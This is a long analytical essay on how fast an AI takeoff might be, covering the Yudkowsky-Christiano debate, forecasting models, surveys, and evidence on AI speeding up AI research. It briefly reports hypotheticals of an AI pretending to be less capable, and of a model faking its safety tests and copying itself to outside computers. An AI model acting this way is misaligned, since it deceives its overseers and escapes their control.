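Towards the end of his post, Alexander writes that Christiano believes "everything will grow at a nice steady rate", and that Yudkowsky believes the same until everyone suddenly dies. At a steady rate, world output would keep doubling about every 25 years, as it does now, but Christiano expects the doubling time to fall to four years and then to one. Alexander explains this correctly earlier in the post, but anyone who remembers only this line will think Christiano predicts ordinary growth.

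Alexander also concludes that Yudkowsky has to assume a path "full of gaps", with an AI that helps a little, then a long stretch in which better technology brings no returns, then superintelligence. He reaches this conclusion by setting aside the chain-reaction comparison, because he sees no equivalent of neutron decay in AI research. He therefore thinks any AI that can consistently improve itself is already critical. But self-improvement can die out in Yudkowsky's model, because each improvement may lead to fewer than one further improvement on average. If that average rises smoothly past 1, the results change abruptly without any gap in the technology. Alexander's objection still has some force, since Yudkowsky needs a reason to think the average will rise quickly.

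Alexander writes that in a fast takeoff, whoever has the first AI will have complete control over the process and could get everything right if they were smart. Yudkowsky expects nearly the opposite, saying in the transcript that the operators will be unable to align the AI, and that if they hold back, somebody else will go ahead and destroy the world.

Alexander's verdict on who won, "Paul absolutely, Eliezer directionally", describes people's opinions, not how events turned out. Forecasters on Metaculus gave Christiano's version of a slow takeoff a 69% chance, about 4% lower than before the debate. In a survey by Rafael Harth, on a scale from 1 (strongly Christiano) to 9 (strongly Yudkowsky), the median answer moved from 5 to 7. Alexander calls the two results similar, but they agree only on the direction of the change, since the Metaculus forecast still favoured Christiano and the survey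 median favoured Yudkowsky.

Other summaries call the two camps "gradualists" and "catastrophists". The second label conflates a sudden change with a disastrous one. Yudkowsky expects everyone to die even if the economy first doubles over four years. A gradual takeoff isn't necessarily safer, either. Alexander ends with the view of Raemon, a LessWrong writer who thinks Christiano's scenario could be more frightening. The strategic situation would keep changing while people tried to carry out their plans, and crude AI systems might kill everyone before any foom.

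### Questions that the summaries merge

A takeoff can be both smooth and short. Suppose transforming the economy requires a training run of a certain size, superintelligence requires one three times as large, and the largest runs triple in size every year. The takeoff then lasts one year, without any jump in capability, whether it happens in 2028 or 2060.

The table gives the two men's positions in the 2021 transcript. A dash means that he took none.

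| Question | Yudkowsky | Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| How long from AI that is mediocre at self-improvement to AI that is great at it? | A month, or an hour | Years |
| How long from there to superintelligence? | – | – |
| Smooth or abrupt? | Smooth on some measures, abrupt in its effects | Smooth at the leading projects, and in its effects |
| Soon or late? | – | Not by 2025 |
| One project or many? | Probably one unusual prototype | A large, competitive industry |
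| Visible in world output beforehand? | No | Yes |

Yudkowsky gave no date, though he said he would be mildly surprised if ten years passed and AI was a big deal but still not generally intelligent. He also didn't insist on a single project. He could imagine dozens of companies pursuing the same goal through many small innovations, and still expected "weird, discontinuous, and fatal" results.

When Yudkowsky says the change would not be visible beforehand, he is referring to total economic output. Alexander describes the view from outside as nothing much changing until a sudden takeoff, or "foom". But Yudkowsky told Christiano that within ten years there might be self-driving cars, a far better Codex, and AI companions earning $100 billion a year. These changes would be obvious to anyone living through them, even though $100 billion is only about a thousandth of annual world output.

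Financial markets might also react before economic output does. A commenter on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* suggested that shares in companies such as Google could rise because investors foresee a windfall. Christiano expected sharply rising valuations to pay for much of the research. Yudkowsky replied that Tesla and Bitcoin had also risen sharply, without much effect on housing or steel production.

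Whether progress is smooth depends on what one measures. After the debate, Matthew Barnett pointed out that the GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend on a standard test of how well a model predicts text. The writer Gwern replied that those scores didn't show at what point a model would become useful. Alexander illustrates the problem with an AI whose score improves by falling one point a year, and which goes from useless at 80 to able to take over the world at 79. Yudkowsky thinks that after a jump, people will always be able to find some smooth trend underneath it.

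Christiano called this "totally bogus". He was willing to predict gradual change in the jobs AI does, the money people pay for it, or its performance on any current benchmark. If Yudkowsky thought those were the wrong measures, he could propose others. This is a fair challenge, because a forecast of abrupt change on some unnamed measure is very hard to test. But Yudkowsky expects the ordinary measures to fail because an AI might hide what it can do. In Alexander's example, an AI with an IQ of 200 doubles its IQ every six months and needs 800 to build a weapon that would destroy humanity. It pretends to be less intelligent for a year, so people see a lull followed by a catastrophe, even though its ability grew steadily.

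Speed and smoothness also matter for different reasons. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that a fast takeoff leaves society little time to respond, while a discontinuous one could produce AI that the safety methods of the time can't handle. Continuity would help even in a fairly fast takeoff, because developers could use each generation of AI to make the next one safe.

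### The words "slow" and "fast"

*“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* objects to the terminology. Its author, Raemon, had long assumed that a slow takeoff was one that took more calendar time. Raemon weakly expects a smooth takeoff, the kind called “slow”, to be faster on average than a sharp one, because AI would be helping to develop AI all along. In a sharp takeoff, people would not seriously apply AI to its own development until near the end. Raemon worries that policymakers who hear “slow” will plan for the wrong situation.

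In *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander goes further and writes that a slow takeoff is, in some sense, necessarily faster than a fast one, because the "slow" curve is higher at every point when the two are overlaid. Yudkowsky had already rejected this picture. In the graph he considers correct, the slow curve starts to rise a little before the fast one peaks and reaches its own peak later.

Whether a slow or a fast takeoff has larger effects sooner depends on how the two are lined up in time. If both reach superintelligence in 2040, the slow one has larger effects before then. If someone finds a missing idea that causes a fast takeoff in 2030, and a slow one would have taken until 2040, the fast one is ahead from 2030 onwards. The definitions of "slow" and "fast" don't determine which comparison is right.

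Besides "smooth" and "sharp", Raemon would accept "soft" and "hard", which have a longer history, or "continuous" and "discontinuous", though he doubts people will stick to words with so many syllables. As the one-year example above shows, none of these pairs specifies how long a takeoff lasts. Others have proposed "long" and "short", or naming the unit, as in "a months-long takeoff". Naming the unit is the clearest option, provided that the speaker also gives a start and end point. In *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, Larsen thinks it is often best to drop an unclear concept and use more precise ones. His list of generally good concepts includes "timelines" and "recursive self-improvement", but not takeoff speed.

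### How both views look from outside

The AI researcher Richard Ngo, in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, points out that even Christiano's takeoff is much faster than any mainstream view predicts. In Christiano's scenario, the world economy grows about five times as fast as it has recently even before the fastest phase begins. Ngo suggests that comparing both men's scenarios with mainstream expectations would be more useful than comparing them with each other.

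Ngo also expects that settling the debate would make relatively little difference to work on AI safety. Alexander disagrees, and thinks people who expect a slower takeoff should put less effort into getting every technical detail right in advance and more into building the capacity to steer governments and companies. Ngo's point matters more for a government that plans for 3% growth, because it would be unprepared for either scenario. For someone who already takes both scenarios seriously, the difference is large, because researchers could test their methods on weaker systems during a few years of visible acceleration but not in a single month.

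### Claims that events have vindicated one side

*Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* reviews Yudkowsky's 2022 list of dangers. The review originally said that he was surrounded by people who had predicted AI's path "pretty precisely". A commenter objected that this described basically only Christiano, whose record was better than Yudkowsky's but not by a huge margin. Another replied that several people had agreed with Christiano's essay at the time. This second commenter had spent a lot of time on Yudkowsky's and MIRI's writing, and said that deferring to it would have led to bad predictions. An AI that improved itself within days or months, before anything remotely comparable existed, had seemed completely implausible in 2018 or 2019. Yudkowsky's defenders now say that he hadn't ruled this out but wasn't forecasting it.

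Yudkowsky has accepted part of the criticism, agreeing that he underestimated how long AI would take to go from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein. Alexander once illustrated a hard takeoff with an AI that is as smart as a cow on 1 January and by 1 February has proved the Riemann hypothesis and begun building a ring around the sun. The real proof came only after years of visible progress in mathematics. Levent Alpöge found it with Claude, and a computer checked it in November 2026.

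The usual reply is that the debate was about a later stage. The 2026 review accepts that the "sharp capabilities gain" Yudkowsky expects has not happened, even though companies already use AI heavily in AI research, and its author expects gradual improvement to continue. One commenter finds the lack of a jump unsurprising, because people still have to guide the research and models can't evaluate their own work for long. Another argues that steady progress could still bring sudden danger, because several versions in a row might seem harmless before one that is only slightly better fakes its safety tests and copies itself to computers outside the company.

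In late 2026, the reply is still correct about the final stretch. Interviewed in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo treats takeoff as the full automation of AI research. That has not happened yet, and his median estimate is that it will by the end of 2028. World output has not come close to doubling in four years either.

The reply is weaker for the earlier stage. By August 2026, AI was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work with only broad direction from people, and there has been no foom in the four months since. Either Yudkowsky's estimate of a month or an hour was too short, or these systems don't yet count as "mediocre" at self-improvement, a term he did not define.

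Christiano now thinks a takeoff that is slow by his own definition is only 40% likely, according to a commenter on the 2026 review who had just spoken to him. The short time left makes that figure easy to understand. If the first one-year doubling of world output began in January 2031, output would have to double over the previous four years for the takeoff to count as slow. With 3% growth in 2027, that would require growth of about 25% in each of the next three years. AI could therefore visibly speed up research for years, as Christiano predicted, and the takeoff could still count as fast.

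## What forecasting models and surveys give for the length of a takeoff

Since 2023, forecasters have built several models that estimate the length of the takeoff from assumptions about research, chips and automation. Their estimates range from a few months to more than ten years, partly because the models define the start and end of the takeoff differently. They also differ in whether they let the supply of chips grow.

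### Davidson's 2023 model

Davidson's 2023 model measures takeoff from AI that could readily do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. The model's central quantity is effective compute, computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Davidson guessed that training AI to do all the tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI to do 20% of them.

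The length of the takeoff then depends on how fast effective compute grows, which the model calculates from spending on chips and research and from the share of research that AI already does. Crossing a 10,000-fold gap in three years takes growth of about 22-fold a year. Davidson expected annual growth of more than fivefold and thought 100-fold was possible. The crossing would take just under six years at fivefold growth and two years at 100-fold.

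He gave these probabilities, all on the condition that human-level AI arrives by 2100:

| What the clock measures | Under 3 months | Under 1 year | Under 3 years | Under 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 20% to 100% of all cognitive tasks | 10% | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| The same, if human-level AI needs 100,000 times less computing power | – | 40% | 70% | 90% |
| From 20% to 100% of AI research tasks | – | 10% | 30% | 70% |

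The bottom row gives longer times because Davidson expected AI to take over AI research before most other work. By the time AI can do a fifth of the economy's tasks, it can do more than a fifth of AI research, and progress has already sped up.

The gap in training compute between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AI that can do all of them is largely a guess. Human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, and making a model three times as large takes roughly ten times the training compute. If that were enough to close the gap, growth of 22-fold a year would close it in nine months. But AI may be so much better suited to some tasks than others that it masters the easiest fifth long before the rest. Davidson also thought businesses would need about ten years to start using AI for nearly all the tasks it could do.

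The model originally predicted human-level AI in 2040, but computing power and algorithms have improved faster than it assumed. With newer data, it predicts the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

### Three years of progress in one

Davidson and Houlden's 2025 model, published by Forethought, starts later, when AI can do all AI research. As an example, they imagine a company replacing each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. They assume that the stock of chips stays fixed from then on and that nobody pauses the work for safety checks or legal review.

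The model measures how many years of AI progress, at the recent pace, fit into one calendar year. It has no end point such as superintelligence. Three years of progress is roughly the gap between GPT-2 and the first ChatGPT, or a 1,000-fold rise in effective compute. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software and half to more computing power, so software alone has to advance by six years to produce three years of total progress.

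Each run of the model drew its inputs at random from a range of values. About 60% of runs fitted at least three years of progress into one year, and about 20% fitted at least ten years into one. About 40% fitted three years into four months.

In a run with every input at its median, AI speeds up software progress eightfold, cutting the time per doubling from three months to 11 days. The returns parameter r falls from 1.2 to zero at the limit on software, which is 11 years of progress, or 88 doublings, away.

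| Years of progress so far | Months since full automation | Length of the next doubling | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 11 days | 1.2 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 9 days | 1.09 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 9 days | 0.98 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 10 days | 0.87 |
| 4 | 10.3 | 14 days | 0.76 |
| 5 | 15 | 27 days | 0.65 |
| 6 | 26 | 79 days | 0.55 |

The company gets about 4.4 years of progress in the first year. Nearly all of the gain comes from the initial eightfold jump, because the pace then rises by only a third before falling.

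Changing one input at a time, and keeping the others at their medians, shows which ones matter most for the first three years of progress:

| Input | Low value | Time taken | High value | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up | 2 | 29 months | 32 | 2 months |
| r at the start | 0.4 | Centuries | 3.6 | 3 months |
| Years of progress before the limit | 6 | 9 months | 16 | 7 months |
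| Equivalent of λ (how well extra researchers add up) | 0.15 | 8 months | 0.6 | 6 months |

The "centuries" come from holding chips fixed while ideas get rapidly harder to find, but in reality the company would buy more. The distance to the limit hardly affects the first three years, but it greatly affects whether ten are possible, because a limit six years away rules them out.

Davidson and Houlden have little evidence for their estimate of the initial speed-up. They cite a survey of five researchers, who estimated on average that overall progress would become 5 times faster. When the same researchers estimated each source of speed-up separately, the average was 14. These answers correspond to speed-ups of 10 and 28 for software alone. A simple growth formula gave 15. Davidson and Houlden chose 8 to be cautious, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found many of the easy improvements.

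They estimated the limit by comparing AI with people. A human brain performs perhaps 10²⁴ operations over a lifetime of learning, and they assumed that training the first AI able to do all AI research would take 10²⁸. Matching human efficiency would therefore be a 10,000-fold improvement. They multiplied this by another 10⁴ to 10¹⁰ for advantages such as more data, better teaching material and learning methods that a brain can't use. They call this estimate a massive remaining uncertainty.

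In a variant of the model, AI speeds up research gradually over the five years before full automation. The chance of fitting ten years of progress into one rises to about a third, though Davidson and Houlden attribute the increase mainly to the more favourable inputs they used for this variant.

### AI 2027 and the model that replaced it

In April 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. The supporting forecast estimates how long human researchers would need to get from one milestone to the next without AI, then divides by how much AI speeds them up. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* gives these figures, with 80% intervals in brackets:

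| Milestone | Median date | Time people alone would need to reach the next milestone | Speed-up of AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25× |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250× |
| Superintelligence | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | – | 2,000× |

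The superhuman researcher can do all AI research as well as the best people, and the superintelligent one is vastly better. Work that takes 19 years at the human pace takes nine months at 25 times that pace and less than one month at 250 times. If the speed-up grows exponentially from 25 to 250 along the way, the work takes about three and a half months, close to the four months between the median dates.

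The takeoff from superhuman researcher to superintelligence lasts nine months if measured between the median dates, and four months in the scenario itself. But nobody has observed people trying to build a superintelligence without AI, and the forecasters' interval for how long that would take, 2.4 years to a million years, is so wide that they come close to admitting they don't know.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, released a new model in December 2025. In this model, takeoff runs from the "automated coder", an AI that can replace a leading company's entire coding staff, to superintelligence, defined as an AI that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, exceeds the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional. The inputs include growth in chips and research staff, how much experiments depend on computing power, and "research taste", the skill of choosing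 good experiments and learning from them.

Research taste largely decides whether the takeoff is fast. For progress to accelerate without more chips, AI's taste has to improve faster than ideas get harder to find. In the new model's median case, taste alone isn't enough, and each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the one before. Doublings get faster in 38% of its runs. In the AI 2027 model, each doubling took about 30% less time than the one before.

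With inputs chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, the model gave a 26% chance that the takeoff would last less than a year and a 43% chance that it would last less than three. Lifland then raised these estimates to 30% and 60%. He made the larger change mainly because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips, which could matter within three years even if software progress stalled.

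Kokotajlo expects a faster takeoff than Lifland, mainly because he thinks research taste will improve more quickly. In April 2026, Kokotajlo set the input for this at 3.0 and Lifland set it at 2.1. Lifland told a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog that changing only Kokotajlo's figure to 2.1 would lengthen the takeoff from 1 year to 1.75 years.

The takeoff might also start sooner than Kokotajlo and Lifland first thought. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. Model runs with an earlier start also tend to have a faster takeoff. Kokotajlo isn't sure this pattern is right, because a later takeoff would begin with far more chips.

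A later update from the AI Futures Project included the time needed to train each new model, which lengthened the forecast takeoff somewhat and made very fast takeoffs less likely. Lifland raised the input for research taste to 2.3 after seeing early results from a new test of it. A third forecaster added a one-in-four chance that unknown delays would make the takeoff last at least six months. All these forecasts now assume that AI development goes as fast as technically feasible, so deliberate slowdowns by companies or governments would make the takeoff longer.

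### How long until progress is ten times as fast

Chan and colleagues show how they reached their figure of about a year and a half from full automation to progress ten times as fast as today's. They begin with software efficiency doubling every 4.5 months, an estimate of the current pace. Averaging past estimates for three areas of AI research gives a λ of 1.40 and a β (how quickly ideas get harder to find) of 1.01. Each doubling therefore takes 2^−0.39, or 76%, of the time of the one before. After nine doublings the pace has risen slightly more than tenfold, and the total time is:

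4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that point, a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The result depends heavily on λ as well as r. A λ of 1.40 means doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as if they helped each other more than they got in each other's way. Davidson and Houlden's central value for their equivalent parameter is 0.3. Using 0.3 with the same r of about 1.4 would lengthen the 17 months to six years.

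The estimate is also longer because it assumes that progress starts at today's pace, although full automation would suddenly add many more researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that it would add the equivalent of about 20 million, with a tenfold uncertainty either way. They divide the text that OpenAI's chips can generate in a day by the amount a model produces on a day-long research task. If these added researchers immediately made progress eight times as fast, as in Davidson and Houlden's median case, the nine doublings would take about two months.

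Chan and colleagues also extrapolate the length of the tasks that AI can complete, which has recently doubled about every three months. If this continues, AI will handle research projects lasting several months by mid-2028. They call the extrapolation tentative, and it concerns when the takeoff might start, not how long it would last.

### What AI researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), in sessions of 40 to 60 minutes held in August and September 2025. They found participants through published papers, conference workshops and personal recommendations, and about one in seven of the 182 people they invited took part. Seven participants worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

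Seventeen participants described a similar path, in which AI first helps with programming, then handles parts of research projects and eventually does research independently. They disagreed about what would happen next. Only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, but 16 interviews included doubts about explosive growth because of technical limits. Eleven participants mentioned computing power as a limit and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between coming up with good research ideas and carrying them out, and many expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate.

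Researchers at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research through steady improvements, while more of the academics saw major obstacles that would need new breakthroughs. Company researchers said their employers encouraged discussion of self-improvement, but one academic said raising it risked looking like "a bit of a crackpot". Company researchers see unreleased systems, which could make them better judges. But the companies have a financial reason to promise rapid progress, and people who expect it are more likely to join them.

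Twenty of the 25 considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Of the 20 who gave a clear view on release, half thought companies would keep systems that automate AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected a public release. If companies keep them internal, outsiders could miss the start of a takeoff and underestimate its length.

The interviews produced no estimate of how long a takeoff would last, and 25 people chosen this way can't represent the field. A larger survey wouldn't necessarily help. In a 2023 survey of AI academics cited by the AI Futures Project, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for machines that can do every human job. Those milestones are so similar that most of the 69-year gap probably comes from the wording.

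### The forecasts by start and end point

Scott Alexander's forecast, made without a model, is a useful comparison. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, he estimates the time from AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to AI that is obviously smarter than the greatest human geniuses in 90% of fields.

| Start | End | Forecast | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks | 100% of cognitive tasks | Davidson, 2023 | 25% under 1 year, 50% under 3 |
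| AI can do 20% of AI research tasks | 100% of AI research tasks | Davidson, 2023 | 10% under 1 year, 30% under 3 |
| AI does all coding | Superintelligence | Lifland, December 2025 | 30% under 1 year, 60% under 3 |
| AI does all coding | Superintelligence | Kokotajlo's inputs, April 2026 | About 1 year |
| AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | Smarter than top geniuses in 90% of fields | Alexander, 2026 | 25% under 1 year, 50% under 4 |
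| AI does all AI research | Superintelligence | AI 2027 forecast | 9 months between median dates |
| AI does all AI research | 1,000 times the effective compute, on fixed chips | Davidson and Houlden, median inputs | 7 months |
| AI does all AI research | 1,000 times the effective compute, on fixed chips | Chan and colleagues' calculation, extended to 1,000-fold | 18 months |

The forecasts that start from full automation of AI research give shorter times. No central estimate is as short as a month, but several models allow a takeoff of a few months.

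All of these numbers depend heavily on judgement. The AI Futures Project says that only some of its inputs are grounded in data and the rest are intuitive guesses. Lifland's final adjustment changed the estimated chance of a takeoff under three years by 17 percentage points, and Kokotajlo trusts the model less on how long the takeoff will last than on when it will start. Even the start date can be very sensitive to a single input. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 inputs in the December 2025 version of the AI Futures Project's model and notes that one of them could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The AI Futures Project has since added two other ways to estimate that date, one based on how much AI speeds up coding and the other on AI companies' revenue.

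The forecasts also share people and evidence, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Davidson built the 2023 model, co-wrote the 2025 one and is among Chan's co-authors. He and Houlden drew partly on AI 2027's interviews with researchers to estimate the initial speed-up, and Lifland reviewed their paper.

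## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

Forecasts of takeoff length rely on guesswork partly because AI companies publish little about how their research is changing. Four measurements would help distinguish a takeoff lasting months from one lasting years. The thresholds in the table are rough.

| What to measure | If the takeoff will last months | If it will last years |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of the research | Nearly all, with few steps that wait for people | People still do or approve an important part |
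| Overall speed-up | About tenfold or more | A few-fold |
| Generation time | A month or less | Several months |
| Successive doublings in efficiency | Already very short, or quickly getting shorter | Months long, and steady or getting longer |

No single row of the table is enough to show how much AI speeds up AI research. AI could write all of a company's code and still speed up its research only slightly, because the rest of the work would take as long as before (Amdahl's law). Ord's model shows that even a series of increasingly large gains would not confirm an intelligence explosion.

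### What companies could report

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures for companies, governments and outside researchers to track. Several concern AI's share of the work. Software could log how researchers divide their time between coding, planning and checking. A company could list the actions its AI systems may take without human approval, which would show where waiting for people could still slow the research. It could also report how much of its computing power runs AI workers, and how much of its research budget goes to computing instead of salaries. The last figure could mislead, since it also rises when experiments get bigger.

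The paper suggests measuring the speed-up by giving the same tasks to people working alone, people working with AI, and AI working alone. These trials need expensive experts, and the results depend on the choice of tasks. Staff surveys are cheaper but less objective. To measure progress itself, companies could report how much less computing power they need each year to reach a fixed level of performance.

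The 14 measures do not include generation time, which is the time between when a company starts using one model for research and when it starts using the successor that model helped build. Companies could calculate this from their own records.

### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and not their quality.

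The fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams. They compared their output with what they would have produced without AI on the same kinds of projects, and the median answer was four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

Even if the gain were exactly fourfold, its effect on the speed of progress could vary widely. Suppose it is equivalent to having four times as many researchers. With Davidson and Houlden's λ of 0.3, software would improve 4^0.3, or 1.5, times as fast. With the λ of 1.40 behind the 17-month forecast, it would improve seven times as fast. Epoch AI estimated that efficiency doubled every eight months up to 2023, and a more recent estimate is every 4.5 months. The more recent pace is 1.8 times as fast, much closer to 1.5 than to seven, though the two estimates may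 not measure quite the same thing.

Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 sped it up about threefold on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to speed it up fourfold.

In another test, Claude agents looked for ways to let a weak model supervise a stronger one. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best expected results in about a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. But people chose the problem and the scoring, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

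Anthropic also tested judgement, using 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. It asked models what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared their answers with the researcher's choice. The best model's suggestion won 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Because Anthropic selected moments when people had gone wrong, the results show that the models improved, but not that Claude has better judgement than its researchers.

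Rapid gains on a well-defined task don't require AI agents to do the research, either. METR examined who had contributed to a public contest to train the small NanoGPT model as quickly as possible. According to 4o4-ai's *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT*, 36 contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes between May 2024 and March 2026. The time halved every four and a half months on average, yet by April the contest's official history credited only four records to AI agents.

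Christiano's model predicts that AI will help a great deal with carrying out research while people still set the direction of that research. Yudkowsky's model is also consistent with this, as long as AI stays below the threshold.

### Whether AI chooses better experiments

*TasteVal* tests how well a model chooses experiments, separately from its skill at running them. The model designs each experiment and interprets the result, while a fixed coding agent does the programming. An attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on one chip or 120 hours of elapsed time. The eight tasks cover work such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. At least two of 24 recruited experts attempted each task under the same conditions, without using AI to design or interpret experiments, and models are compared with the best human attempt.

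Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, so it needed 10 hours of computing to reach a score that took the expert 23 hours. The 95% range for that ratio is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. Among leading models, this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

The models' final scores, relative to the experts' scores, doubled every 14.6 months throughout. This rate did not accelerate, even though AI is reaching an expert's result much sooner than before. Both trends can hold because many of the tasks have a theoretical best score, and gains may get harder as a model approaches it.

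The efficiency trend matters for generation time because *TasteVal* runs its experiments one after another, so an AI that needs half the computing also waits half as long. In the paper, adding this trend to the AI Futures Project's model raises the chance that better research taste alone sets off runaway progress from 51% to 88%, and moves the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. Both changes depend on the trend continuing and on results from tasks with quick, clear feedback applying to frontier research.

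AI is weaker at choosing which problems to work on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to pick the better of two AI safety proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had models write proposals from the literature available in 2025 and compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did much worse on specific approaches. Agreement with people is an imperfect standard, since a better researcher might disagree with them. Still, AI would need to choose good problems as well as good experiments for self-improvement to run without people.

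### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, illustrates this with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A researcher gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The loss is the average of this number over every token in the test text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

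OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record on 22 November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that developers should use loss as a shared measure of progress. OpenAI calculated the loss on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) lists the main values, which the right-hand column converts into probabilities.

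| Model or range | Loss | Constant probability for the right token that gives the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A recent model that solved open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to pretraining loss over time. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Going from 0.76 to Pachocki's range would take roughly three years at the earlier rate and five or six months at the later one.

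The comparison starts from a very slow period. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Loss fell from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 over about three and a half years, an average of 0.04 a year. The rate in 2026 is between three and four times that average.

### How much credit AI deserves

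AI systems doing research could have caused the faster fall, but so could bigger training runs, better data or human ideas. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problems, applied two years of human research at once, and used computing power it had not been able to put to good use before. OpenAI's Greg Brockman similarly described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research. gw calls this the explanation that others have to beat, but doesn't claim that it is definitely right.

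The timing supports gw. A model released in February or March 2026 mostly used methods that researchers had developed in 2025 or earlier. In March, AI working with only broad direction from people did just 1% of Anthropic's research and development. If the same was roughly true at OpenAI, AI working largely alone can't explain the start of the fall, though coding assistants may have helped. AI could have contributed more to later models. Pachocki himself suggests that AI might bring an avalanche of pretraining advances "as soon as 2027".

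Raschka would like to see loss plotted against the computing power used in training. That graph would show whether bigger runs alone explain the fall in loss or whether methods and data also improved. Because the test uses code, training on more code could lower the loss without improving the model as much elsewhere.

Part of the break might also come from the measurement. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI accepts that its test sample is small. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape is an artefact, but he points out that OpenAI switched to a larger vocabulary of tokens with GPT-4o, which tends to make each token harder to predict. If OpenAI did not correct for the switch, the record understates progress before 2026 and exaggerates the break.

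Anthropic's models also began to improve faster in late 2025. The blogger nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI had roughly doubled its rate of progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's rate doubled over a year later. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic's acceleration could have come from adopting the same training method later rather than from coding agents. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three of four measures and linked it to reasoning models.

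Access to a company's internal evidence has not settled how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic let METR examine its internal evidence but redacted most of what METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) replots a graph from the assessment and finds that a one-off jump with the Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast, fits it well.

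AI has probably contributed to the acceleration in 2026, but human research and unused computing power could account for much of it. A company could find out more by randomly giving some research teams less access to AI and comparing their results with those of other teams.

### What loss leaves out

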